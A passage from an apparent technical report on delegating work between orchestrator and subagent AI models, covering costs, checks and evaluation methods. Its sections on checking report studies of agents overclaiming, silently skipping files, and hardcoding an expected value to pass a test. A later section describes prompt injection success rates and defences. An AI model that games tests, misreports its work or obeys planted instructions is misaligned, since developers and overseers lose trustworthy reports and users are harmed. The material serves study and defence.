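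In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained an even smaller leader, ParaManager, which has 4 billion parameters and directs three open models with 20 to 30 billion each. It can make up to four calls at once in each of 12 rounds, so several models can work on the same problem and check each other's answers. When ParaManager stops making calls, one of the larger models, GPT-OSS-20B, writes the final answer.

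Yuan and colleagues first trained ParaManager on 4,470 successful runs, including some in which the orchestrator recovered from a failed call. They then used reinforcement learning with four rewards, for correct answers, valid tool calls, variety (using several tools and parallel calls) and efficiency. The efficiency reward is highest while token use and tool costs stay within a budget, and falls to zero at twice the budget. Unlike in ToolOrchestra, a run with a wrong answer can still receive the other three rewards.

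Across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming, ParaManager averaged 70.5%. The best single model, GPT-OSS-20B, averaged 66.9% when the most common of its eight answers to each question was used. ParaManager scored only 66.5% when it had to make its calls one after another, so making calls in parallel seems important to its success. However, it needs a lot of computation and time, averaging 55,000 tokens and nearly nine minutes per mathematics question.

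ParaManager did not help with programming. It scored 39.5% and 41.5% on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, while Qwen3-30B, one of the models it directed, scored up to 39.8% and 43.3% without it.

### When a weak leader is enough

The orchestrators' different jobs explain why these results seem to conflict with the ProgramBench experiments by Samway and colleagues, in which replacing Sol with Luna as the orchestrator lowered the score by 18 points. The ProgramBench orchestrator wrote the program itself after the planners had reported, so its own ability limited the result. Orchestrator-8B mainly had to choose the next request and the model to answer it, and could leave the hardest reasoning to GPT-5.

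Luna also led other copies of Luna, so no stronger model could make up for its mistakes. Orchestrator-8B was trained to lead and had models far stronger than itself to call. The training helped, but even Qwen3-8B, which lacked it, reached 30.6% when it could call strong models, compared with 4.7% without them.

The kind of task probably matters too. An exam question has one short answer, so an orchestrator can ask two models and compare their answers. A large program has many parts that must fit together, so the orchestrator has to divide the work, keep track of the design and notice when parts are incompatible. In one of their prompts, Samway and colleagues tell the leader to give its subagents independent tasks that won't conflict, which already requires a good understanding of the program.

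A small trained orchestrator therefore looks promising for questions that can be split into parts for stronger models to answer. Neither *ToolOrchestra* nor Yuan and colleagues tested one on building a large program, a task for which the evidence still favors a strong model as the leader.

### Choosing an arrangement

The table compares the four alternatives with the usual arrangement of a strong orchestrator and small subagents.

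| Arrangement | What decides when the strong model works | Suitable tasks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong orchestrator with small subagents | The strong model, which leads throughout | Long jobs with a lot of searching or testing; software whose parts must fit together | The strong model rereads a growing context and depends on the subagents' reports |
| Cascade | A check on the small model's answer | Large numbers of short requests with a reliable check, such as tests | Confident wrong answers pass the check |
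| Router | A classifier that reads the request | Mixed requests whose wording shows how hard they are, such as customer messages | Difficulty may appear only after work begins |
| Advisor | The small model, a fixed rule or a trained controller | Long tasks with mostly routine steps and a few hard decisions | The small model may ask too late or ignore the advice |
| Trained small orchestrator | The small model, after training for the role | Large numbers of hard questions that stronger models can answer in parts | It needs training and strong models to call on, and hasn't proved itself on large programs |

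## Wrong reports, checking and the cost of errors

An orchestrator usually receives only its subagents' reports, so delegation saves money only if the orchestrator can catch enough of the errors in those reports without redoing the work.

### How an error reaches the result

A missed file is the hardest error to notice. If a subagent overlooks a third tax function in the online shop, the orchestrator fixes the two it knows about and their tests pass, but customers who pay by invoice still pay the tax twice.

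A subagent may also report what it expected to find. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave a model a mathematical proof with a planted error and asked it to sign off on the proof. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form, apparently from memory, without mentioning the change. It also claimed to have checked the argument line by line. A subagent that has seen thousands of ordinary tax functions could misread an unusual one in the same way.

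When a subagent writes code, it can make a test pass without solving the problem. In *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, Mane (2026) draws on several months of running his own agents on a mix of frontier, rented and local models. He built a task whose honest result was a failing test. In 10 of 13 configurations, all with models from one family, the local agent passed the test by writing the expected value directly into the code. A report that all tests passed would not reveal this. The experiment was informal and run by one engineer, who doesn't say how many times he ran each configuration.

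Mane also warns that some steps only look mechanical. A subagent told to "update the config to match" may find two conflicting values and have to decide which one was intended. A cheap model confidently picks one, and every later step relies on that choice.

The orchestrator can make an error worse by dropping the subagent's doubts. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding session in which a subagent suggested that one part of an audio player might not be receiving sound. The final report stated as fact that this part carried no audio, although no test had isolated it as the cause. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

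### How often reports are wrong

Yang and colleagues compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports, and three or more in 13%. The agents wrote these reports for developers, and the researchers left reports from subagents to orchestrators for future work. A subagent with a narrow search task has less to get wrong, so fewer of its reports may contain such claims.

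Smyth and colleagues tested a task closer to a subagent's usual job. They asked 12 models to review collections of 100 to 519 files, such as the code of a billing service or a software team's backlog, and report the main problems. A program counted a file as read if at least one line unique to that file had appeared in the model's context. Even by this lenient standard, the models skipped at least one file in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the final report either claimed a full review or didn't disclose the skipped files.

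The table shows the results for six of the models, with 100 runs each. The last column gives the misleading reports as a share of the incomplete reviews.

| Model | Saw every file | Admitted a gap | Misleading report | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 75 | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 56 | 95% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 47 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 62 | 83% |
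| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 40 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 36 | 59% |

Small models weren't consistently worse. Luna saw all the files about half as often as Sol, but the two were equally unlikely to disclose that they had missed some. Qwen3.8-27B, which fits on one GPU, saw all the files more often than Sonnet or Opus did. Paying for a larger model isn't enough to avoid misleading reports, though Opus was clearly the most likely of the six to disclose what it had missed.

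Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. The models reported 83% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full, but only 2% of the rest. Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, while runs that saw every file missed 32%.

In a separate experiment, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents. With subagents, the share of planted defects that the agents reported rose from 50% to 70%, and the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. Among the incomplete reviews, the number with misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, but the number that admitted a gap fell more sharply, from 66 to 12. Outright false claims of a full review made up a smaller share of the incomplete reviews, and silent omissions a larger one. The orchestrator probably had no information about what its subagents had skipped, so it could not disclose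 the gaps.

Claims of success need more checking than admissions of failure. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested coding agents that build or improve other agents, and compared their final reports with the records. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol gave assurances about a program that it had changed since last running it. Similarly, in a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, Yang and colleagues found that 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

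### Checks that cost less than the work

Some of the most useful checks don't need a model. A harness already records every tool call, so it could measure a subagent's coverage much as Smyth and colleagues did. For the tax search, it could run a plain text search for "tax" and note in the report that the subagent opened 14 of the 17 matching files. That would alert the orchestrator to the gap without it having to read any of the files.

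A harness can also match quotations to their sources, as Delegent's does. This catches invented text, but not omissions or real quotations that don't support the claim. In one of the sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent ran a code checker and kept only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It then reported that everything was clean. The line meant only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error. An orchestrator that receives the quotation with the claim has a chance to detect the mismatch.

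Tests cost little to run, and the orchestrator or harness should run the final ones itself instead of relying on the subagent's report. The subagent must not be able to edit the tests, and keeping a few hidden from it helps, because a hardcoded answer will usually fail a test with different numbers. Tests can also pass without covering everything the subagent claims. One agent in the sessions tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and said that it should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it.

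Code also needs a reviewer, but the reviewer doesn't have to repeat the work. Mane recommends that the reviewer read the change and its specification, and skip the session that produced it. If the subagent read 60,000 tokens to produce the change, having Claude Fable 5.2 read them all for the first time would cost $0.48. Having it read a change and specification totaling 3,000 tokens would cost about 2 cents, and a function that returns one fixed number is easy to spot in a few lines.

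When a step has a single right answer, a cheap model's errors can be corrected by running it several times and taking a vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied this to a 20-disk puzzle that takes 1,048,575 moves. If a model is right more than half the time on each move, enough votes will settle on the right answer. Of the proprietary models compared, GPT-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected cost, although GPT-4.1-nano had cheaper tokens and o3-mini made fewer errors. More expensive reasoning models would have cost more even if they had never made a mistake. But voting can't correct an error that every run shares, such as when three subagents all search for "tax" and miss a function that uses the term "VAT".

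A strong model can also compare a report with the full record of the session. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the records and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them. With a procedure based on the types of error they had found, it caught 87% and raised fewer false alarms. But having a frontier model search the whole session is expensive, so it makes much more sense before a company deploys new software than after every search.

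When several agents pass work along a chain, it helps to know which one introduces the errors. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much each agent's work deteriorated and subtracted the part that its inputs explained. They then gave retrieved documents to the agent with the largest remaining decline. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points over a system without retrieval, with 16% more tokens. Some of that gain might have come from adding documents anywhere, but the small increase in tokens suggests that a system doesn't need equally thorough checks at every step.

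### Work without an acceptance check

Mane's main rule is to assign each step based on how its result will be checked. If the developer or orchestrator can write the acceptance check before the step runs, the step is labor and goes to the cheapest model that passes the check. Otherwise, the step is judgment and goes to a strong model. For example, applying a described fix to 40 files is labor because a test or text search can confirm each one, while deciding what caused an outage is judgment.

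The rule also bars a model from reviewing its own work. The reviewer returns pass, fail or escalate, and a dispute it can't settle goes to a stronger model instead of back into the same loop. Mane also tracks the share of each model's work that reviewers accept unchanged. A falling share may be the only sign that an update or a longer context has made a model worse.

The rule is probably most useful for work that changes something. Applied strictly, it would exclude a lot of searching, because nobody can write a complete check for "find every place that calculates sales tax" without already knowing the answer. But small models searched well enough in Delegent that the orchestrator solved as many tasks as before, and Mane counts gathering facts about an outage as labor. For searches, an orchestrator can confirm what the subagent found and use a coverage check to estimate what it missed.

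### When delegation pays

A simple formula combines the cost of the work with the cost of mistakes. Suppose a small model does a subtask at a cost of c_small, and checking the result costs *v*. The small model succeeds with probability *p*, and the check catches a share *d* of its errors. When the check catches an error, the large model redoes the subtask at a cost of c_large. An error that the check misses causes a loss of *L*.

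Every delegated subtask costs c_small + *v*. A share (1 − *p*) · *d* also needs the large model, and a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) leads to the loss. Delegation pays if the total is lower than the cost of using the large model from the start:

c_small + *v* + (1 − *p*) · *d* · c_large + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) · *L* < c_large

Suppose a subtask costs $0.02 on the small model and $0.50 on the large one, and checking the small model's result costs $0.05. The small model succeeds 90% of the time, and the check catches 80% of its errors. The large model then redoes the 8% of subtasks with caught errors, which adds an average of $0.04 per subtask. Delegation therefore costs $0.02 + $0.05 + $0.04 = $0.11, or $0.39 less than using the large model from the start. Since 2% of subtasks end in an undetected error, delegation saves money as long as such an error costs less than $0.39 / 0.02 = $19.50.

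The table changes one number at a time. The two alternative detection rates are those of GPT-6 Astra with and without the special procedure.

| Change to the example | Delegation pays if a missed error costs less than |
|---|---|
| None | $19.50 |
| The check catches 60% of errors | $10.00 |
| The check catches 87% of errors | $29.70 |
| The small model succeeds 70% of the time | $5.20 |
| The check costs $0.20 | $12.00 |
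| The check costs $0.44 or more | Never |

The last row is what Mane calls the "verification tax". If the reviewer has to read everything the small model read, the expensive reading has only moved to the review step. Having Fable read a 60,000-token session would cost $0.48, which is already over the limit. A cheaper small model wouldn't help, because even a free one would raise the limit by only 2 cents.

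Checking isn't always worthwhile either. Without a check, the small model costs $0.02 plus a 10% chance of the loss, which is cheaper than checking if an error costs less than about $1.13. So in this example, the orchestrator should accept the work unchecked if an error costs less than that, check it if an error costs up to $19.50, and give the subtask to the large model if an error costs more.

When users challenged a false claim, Yang and colleagues recorded an average of 12.7 minutes of agent activity to sort out the problem, with a median of 5.6 minutes. If a developer who costs $100 an hour waits throughout, a missed error costs about $21 on average, slightly above the $19.50 limit, and at least $54 in the slowest tenth of cases. These amounts leave out the developer's own reading and typing, and any damage done before somebody noticed. An ordinary coding error therefore costs close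 to the break-even amount, while a wrong refund or a leaked customer record costs far more.

The formula favors the large model by assuming that it makes no errors. Suppose it gets 2% of subtasks wrong and nobody checks its work. Its undetected errors are then almost as common as those of the small model with a check, and the limit rises from $19.50 to about $244. The formula also ignores false alarms. If the check wrongly rejects a tenth of the small model's good work, the limit falls to $17.25.

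### Research that prices mistakes

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, rank models by a similar sum, which also puts a price on waiting:

total cost = price of the model's answer + price of waiting × time + price of an error, if the answer is wrong

Researchers tested cascades, which try a small model first, on 250 of the hardest questions in a mathematics benchmark. When waiting cost nothing, sending every question straight to the large model was generally better once an error cost more than $0.10. They conclude that companies automating meaningful human work should usually choose the most powerful model available, because a mistake costs far more than the tokens.

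That limit is a small fraction of the $19.50 in the example, mainly because the strongest models in their tests cost only 1 to 10 cents per answer, which left little to save. A cascade that saves 1 cent per question and gets one more question in ten wrong breaks even when an error costs $0.10. In the delegation example, the small model saves 39 cents per subtask and lets through one error in every fifty subtasks. The two results are compatible because the break-even cost of an error in both is the saving per subtask divided by the rate of additional undetected errors.

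The quality of the check mattered in their experiments as well. One cascade beat the large model in most scenarios, including some in which an error cost $10,000. Its first model, Llama 3.1 405B, was worse at mathematics than a smaller Llama model but better at recognizing its own mistakes. Adding a cost of $0.50 per minute of waiting also changed the result. Because the large model reasoned for longer, cascades then remained competitive until an error cost about $10. The experiments tested models from 2024 and 2025 on mathematics questions, so the dollar amounts will become outdated before the method does.

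Zellinger and Thomson also use medical diagnosis to show how to estimate the price of an error from public data. They put the average malpractice payment at about $500,000 and estimate that one wrong diagnosis in 1,500 leads to a payment, which gives $333 per error. At that price, the check in the delegation example would have to catch about 99% of the small model's errors to justify delegation. Even $333 is too low for most purposes, because it counts only what the doctor or insurer pays, not the harm to the patient.

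### Instructions planted in what a subagent reads

Outsiders cause some wrong reports deliberately, by putting text in a web page, email or code file to make an agent act against its user's wishes. This is called prompt injection. When an orchestrator delegates its reading to a small model, the small model takes on most of this exposure, so its resistance matters more than the large model's. In Mane's test, the local agent followed a harmless instruction planted in a project's README file 16 times out of 20.

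Providers' current models resist prompt injection much better than those of early 2026. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reported Anthropic's May figures for browser agents. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against Claude Opus 4.8. Safeguards reduced the Opus 4.8 rate to 0.5%. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes that model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every such test.

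*Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models in resisting attackers who adapted their attempts, both in coding and in operating a computer. It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's test, and most of its remaining weakness was in work with graphical screens. A developer can therefore let Haiku read code and documents with little extra risk, but has more reason to use a larger model for browsing unfamiliar websites.

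The orchestrator could also mistake a planted instruction for a legitimate one and include it in the subagent's brief, where it looks like an ordinary request. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of openly malicious requests in Claude Code, compared with 66.6% for Haiku 4.5. In tests on operating a computer, it refused about 82.6%, more than Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5. In both settings it failed to refuse roughly one harmful request in six, although Anthropic ran most of these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in its products.

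Open models on a developer's own hardware don't come with a provider's safeguards, so the harness has to limit the damage they can do. A subagent that can only search and read can't delete files or send messages, even if a web page contains instructions to do so. It can still return a false report, so the orchestrator should check any instruction or surprising claim in that report before acting on it with its wider permissions.

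## Judging a model in the subagent role

Most published benchmarks test how well each model does a whole task alone. The resulting standalone score can be a poor guide to choosing a subagent. An in-role evaluation puts the model into the system it will work in and measures how well the whole system does.

*Delegent* gives the clearest example of standalone scores failing to predict how useful models are as subagents. Working alone on 30 DeepSWE tasks, Qwen3.8-27B solved five and MiniCPM5-2B solved none. When GPT-6.1 Sol used them as subagents on 50 tasks from the same benchmark, it solved 29 with Qwen and 30 with MiniCPM. Sol's own cost was $0.70 per task with one and $0.71 with the other. A developer who looked only at standalone scores would have rejected MiniCPM, which is small enough to run on a laptop.

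### Why standalone scores mislead

Suppose a coding task has ten stages, and a small model gets each one right 80% of the time. If it works alone and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes only about 11% of tasks. The same success rate is quite useful in a subagent, because the small model may do only the searching and testing, and a stronger model can discard a bad result or repeat the request.

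A model can score well on its own and still be a poor subagent. Coding benchmarks usually test the finished code and ignore the model's report on it, which may be all an orchestrator sees. A model can also be bad at carrying out another model's plan, as GLM-5.1 was in AgentCARD when Opus 4.6 did the planning.

Standalone scores are more predictive when the subagent does more of the task. When Sol was not told to do the coding itself, it solved six fewer tasks with MiniCPM than with Qwen. The orchestrator in AOrchestra does none of the work itself, and replacing Gemini 3 Flash with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the subagent lowered the GAIA score by 12 points. A weaker subagent may also need more attempts, as MiniCPM did even when Sol was told to do the coding.

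### What published evaluations measure

When Anthropic launched Claude Haiku 5.5, it recommended the model as a coding subagent for Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5. The results table in the announcement starts with two tests of office work that a model does alone. On the first, GDPval-AA, Haiku 5.5 scored 1620, compared with 1437 for GPT-6 Luna and 1840 for Sonnet 5.5. These are Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 220 points means that Sonnet's work would win about 78% of comparisons with Haiku's. The ratings can help someone choose between the two for a whole job, but they don't measure how well Haiku finds code for Sonnet.

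Independent testers also mostly test models in isolation. The company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index, and its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* lists a weighted average cost per index task. That cost is more informative than a token price because it reflects how many tokens each model uses. The table shows results from November 9, 2026, as reported in Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) and Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026).

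| Model and effort setting | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder, max | 44 | $6.95 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, max | 36 | $0.41 |
| Muse Ember, max | 36 | $0.14 |
| GPT-6 Luna, max | 28 | $0.15 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, medium | 25 | $0.09 |

Ember, Haiku and Luna have the same prices for output and new input. Ember and Haiku get the same score, but Ember costs a third as much per task because its cached input is 60% cheaper and it writes about a third as many tokens. Muse Wonder, Meta's larger model, scores eight points more than Ember for about 50 times the cost. The index can't show whether Muse Wonder would still do better than Ember if both only ran searches for a stronger model.

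The effort setting matters almost as much as the choice of model. Haiku scores 36 at maximum effort but 25 at medium, the default, so a developer who picks it for the higher score and leaves the setting alone gets the weaker performance.

Two models with the same index score can also have different strengths. Artificial Analysis measured 40.9% for Ember and 32.8% for Haiku on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. Haiku led by 34.9% to 27.2% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. On a test of factual knowledge, Ember answered 21.1% of questions correctly and Haiku 34.7%. But Ember declined to answer 64% and got about 15% wrong, and its hallucination rate was half of Haiku's. That may make Ember more useful as a subagent that looks things up, since an orchestrator can act on "not found" but may not notice an invented answer.

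The harness affects scores too. Meta lists 39.2% for Haiku on Terminal-Bench 4.0 instead of 32.8%, because it used the best result published with any harness. Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index tests each model in a coding tool, usually one from the model's maker. Ember scored 46 in Muse Code, Haiku 37 in Claude Code and Luna 31 in Codex. A developer who plans to run all three in Claude Code can't tell from these scores how much of its lead Ember would keep.

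Older results show larger gaps. Anthropic reports that Haiku 4.5 solved 73.3% of SWE-bench Verified. Princeton University's HAL leaderboard, which runs models in its own agents, lists a score of 44% on a smaller version of the benchmark under *Claude Haiku 4.5 High (October 2025)*. That run cost $65.31 and had one of the leaderboard's best trade-offs between accuracy and cost. *Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025)*, the entry for the model with less reasoning, shows no such trade-off on any of five benchmarks. On one of them, SciCode, the run cost $232.36 and solved nothing. Anthropic was recommending the model as a subagent at the time, and these results neither support nor refute that advice.

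Index scores are comparable only within one version of the index. On September 2, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Muse Spark 1.3 among the models scoring 59 or more. The company then replaced one of the index's benchmarks and switched another to a harder version. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* now gives the model a score of 37.

### Benchmarks for a single role

Some newer benchmarks hold one role fixed and vary the other. *LoopArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models as managers of a coding agent, called the worker, which always ran on Qwen3.7-Plus. After each round of coding, a temporary copy of the worker summarized the progress and cited the steps that supported each claim. The model under test, called the controller, read this summary and either gave the worker its next assignment or stopped the job. The controller had no tools and couldn't look at the code.

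Wang and colleagues ran each controller three times on 80 long programming tasks, or 240 runs per controller. They also ran two baselines. In one, the worker received the task and worked alone until it finished. In the other, called fixed control, a program repeated the original goal after each round. The costs below assume no prompt caching, so they overstate the practical cost of long runs. The last column divides the cost per run by the share of tasks solved.

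| Controller | Solved | Cost per run | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | $2.61 | $9 |
| Program that repeats the goal | 31.3% | $9.47 | $30 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33.8% | $11.58 | $34 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 34.2% | $12.69 | $37 |
| GLM 5.2 | 24.2% | $11.97 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.8% | $20.63 | $61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.3% | $34.68 | $96 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.3% | $32.66 | $115 |

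Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, solved the same number of tasks as Opus 4.8 at little more than half the cost. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the cheapest controller when counting only its own calls, at $0.15 per run. It was the most expensive in total because it had the worker take so many steps that a run cost nearly three times as much as with either Qwen model.

The baselines are sobering. Two of the six controllers did worse than the program that repeats the goal, and none matched its cost per solved task. Even the best controller's lead of five points over that program is uncertain, because the 95% margin of error would be about ±8 points if all 240 runs were independent. (They aren't, since each task appears three times.)

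Wang and colleagues also built a much cheaper test from recorded runs. The model being tested answers 160 multiple-choice questions, and no worker has to run. Each question shows a progress summary and four possible next assignments. To find the right answer, the researchers carried out all four assignments twice from the same saved state, and kept the question only if the same assignment won both times. The best model got 61.9% right and the worst 43.1%.

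The worst was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which did well on the full tasks. Over all six models, though, the rank correlation between the quiz and the full tasks is 0.70 (1 would be a perfect match), close to the 0.74 that Wang and colleagues report for shortened versions of the tasks, which still cost about 40% as much as the full ones. Six models are too few to say whether the quiz or the shortened tasks are the better substitute.

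*ClawArena-Team* (2026) also tests the orchestrator. The main agent creates its own subagents and chooses each one's instructions, tools, folders and type of model. If the main agent can read only text, the harness replaces images with a placeholder, so the agent has to delegate them to a subagent that can read images. This keeps a strong orchestrator from doing everything itself. Scripts check the results of all 258 rounds.

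In their main comparison, Ruan and colleagues kept Gemini 3 Flash as the orchestrator and used one subagent model at a time on three benchmarks. They also compared their system, AOrchestra, with others that used the same model. Gemini 3 Flash scored 66.06% on GAIA in OpenHands, an existing agent framework, and 80.00% in AOrchestra. This 14-point gain from changing the system was slightly larger than the difference between the two subagent models.

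A role can also be narrow enough to test against human judgment. To choose a grader for their accounting benchmark, Benchek and colleagues compared ten model setups with the majority vote of three experts, who each judged the same 120 answers on a total of 1,687 yes-or-no criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with the majority 97.1% of the time. It tied with Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.970 on a score that combines missed passes and false passes. A model of the same name was the most wasteful controller in LoopArena, so a cheap model that grades very well can still be a poor controller.

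### An in-role evaluation, step by step

A developer can run a similar test on a small scale:

1. Collect tasks that resemble the real work and have a reliable check, such as hidden tests. The orchestrator should solve some of them and fail others.
2. Fix the orchestrator, the harness, the instruction that governs delegation, the effort settings and the limits on steps and time.
3. Run the tasks without delegation, then with the strong model as its own subagent.
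4. Run the same tasks with each small model as the subagent and change nothing else.
5. Record how many tasks each arrangement solved, what all its models cost together, how long it took and how many calls each model made.
6. Compare a sample of the subagents' reports with what they should have found.

Both runs in step 3 are necessary. The run without delegation shows whether subagents help at all, and the run with strong subagents separates the effect of delegating from the effect of using a cheaper model. Gu and Lin included strong subagents, but their coding tests had no run without delegation. Even in the run they describe as using the frontier model alone, Sol started copies of itself on 98% of the DeepSWE tasks.

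The main financial result is the cost per solved task:

cost per solved task = spending on all models, failed attempts included / number of tasks solved

A published "cost per successful task" may not measure whether the task was done correctly. Sharma and Mehta divide total cost by the number of tool calls that have the right format and run without an error, so a search for "tax" in the wrong folder counts as a success. In one of their tables, an 8-billion-parameter model costs 0.11 times as much per success as a large one, but they label the values "representative" and tell readers to fill in their own measurements.

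Cost per solved task can also favor a system that solves only the easy tasks. In Ruan and colleagues' GAIA results, the system cost $0.21 per solved task with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the subagent and $0.99 with Gemini 3 Flash, but it solved 20 more of the 165 questions with Gemini. Those extra answers cost about $5.40 each. Whether they are worth that price depends on how much an unanswered question costs, so a developer should look at both the cost per solved task and the number of tasks solved.

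Reports need separate scores for accuracy and completeness. Suppose 20 search briefs have 60 correct locations in total. Subagent A reports 50 locations, of which 48 are right, so it is 96% accurate and 80% complete. Subagent B reports 70, of which 56 are right, so it is 80% accurate and 93% complete. B gives the orchestrator 14 wrong locations to check, while A misses 12 correct ones. If the orchestrator can check a location by opening one line, B is probably the better choice.

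Someone has to know the 60 answers in advance. A developer can take them from bugs the team has already fixed, or plant defects, as Smyth and colleagues did in their file reviews. If there are many reports, a cheap model can score them once it has matched human graders on a sample. The test by Benchek and colleagues is a good example to follow, and the experts in it agreed with one another on 92.8% of judgments.

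A replay test costs much less than running whole tasks. The harness saves the briefs from past runs, along with the state of the repository at each point, and gives the same briefs to every candidate. With Haiku 5.5, a subagent run of 14 steps costs about a cent, so a hundred briefs cost about a dollar. The test shows which model writes better reports, but not how the orchestrator uses them. It makes sense to use it to drop the weakest candidates, then run whole tasks with the two or three that remain.

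### What can distort the result

An instruction may suit one model better than another. Gu and Lin kept the tasks they had used while writing their instruction out of the test, which prevents one kind of bias, but MiniCPM still depended on the instruction, while Qwen did nearly as well without it. If a developer spends a week improving the instruction for one subagent and then swaps in another, the second model has a disadvantage unrelated to its ability. A fair comparison gives each candidate the same amount of tuning or tests them all with a plain, untuned instruction.

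A strong orchestrator can make up for a bad subagent by redoing its work. The number of solved tasks then stays the same, and the problem shows up only in the orchestrator's calls and cost. *Delegent* has a mild example, in which two small models, Qwen and MiniCPM, weren't quite interchangeable as subagents. On SWE-bench Pro, Sol solved 63 tasks with Qwen and 62 with MiniCPM, but with MiniCPM it made 23.1 calls of its own per task instead of 19.9, and cost 21% more. The cost difference was 19% on SWE-bench Verified and only 1% on DeepSWE.

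Benchmarks that are too easy hide differences for the same reason. Gu and Lin tested search on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus. Sol answered 193 alone and 192 with Qwen's help, so it could probably have recovered from many bad reports. Tasks that are too hard don't help either, because the orchestrator fails whatever its subagents report. Adding a subagent that always returns an empty report can test the benchmark itself. If the system solves as many tasks with this subagent as with a real one, the benchmark can't measure the quality of the reports, though it can still measure cost. LoopArena's program that repeats the goal provides the same check for controllers.

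The choice of tasks can also bias the results. Gu and Lin sampled their coding tasks from those that every system had finished without an infrastructure failure. That is reasonable if the failures came from the researchers' own servers. But if a small model tends to crash the harness or run out of memory, excluding those tasks makes it look more reliable than it is. In its own tests, a company should count any failure caused by the subagent against it.

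Finally, the results apply only to the orchestrator tested. With the same instruction, the same two small models reduced Opus 5.5's cost by less than half as much as they reduced Sol's. Wang and colleagues used one worker in their main experiment, so their ranking might change with a different one. Testing several orchestrators quickly becomes expensive. For example, testing five subagents under three orchestrators, with three runs of each of 50 tasks, would take 2,250 runs, or about $1,800 at 80 cents per run. Most developers already know which orchestrator they want, so they can test with that one and repeat the test with the best two subagents if they switch.

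### How many tasks are enough

Small tests can't rule out a moderate loss of quality. If two systems each solve a share *p* of *n* tasks, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about:

margin = 1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

On DeepSWE, Sol solved 29 of 50 tasks both with its own subagents and with Qwen. The margin of error on the difference is ±19 percentage points, so over many such tasks, the team with Qwen could solve nearly a fifth more of the tasks or a fifth fewer. "No loss" here means that the researchers didn't detect one. Pooling all three coding benchmarks, where each system solved 138 of 175 tasks, narrows the margin to about ±9 points.

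On the search questions, both systems answered 663 of 694 correctly, with a margin of only about ±2 points, so the evidence for "no loss" is much stronger here. But Sol made only 31 mistakes, and two points is about 15 questions, so the results are still compatible with about 50% more mistakes. If each mistake has serious consequences, that possible increase matters more than the small change in accuracy.

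Even the standalone comparison is weaker than it looks. If two equally good models had succeeded on five of 60 attempts between them, all five successes would have come from the same model about 5% of the time. Nobody doubts that the 27-billion-parameter model is the better programmer, but 30 tasks each are barely enough to show it.

The formula treats the two sets of results as unrelated, which wastes information when both systems do the same tasks. Some tasks are easy for both and some are too hard for both, and these reveal nothing about which system is better. In a paired comparison, only the tasks that one system solves and the other doesn't affect the result. If these make up a share *d* of the tasks and split evenly, the margin is:

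margin = 1.96 × √(*d* / *n*)

The table shows how this helps for systems that each solve 58% of tasks. The first row shows what to expect if the results were unrelated.

| Tasks that only one system solves | Margin with 50 tasks | Tasks needed for a margin of ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | ±19 points | 750 |
| 20% | ±12 points | 310 |
| 10% | ±9 points | 150 |

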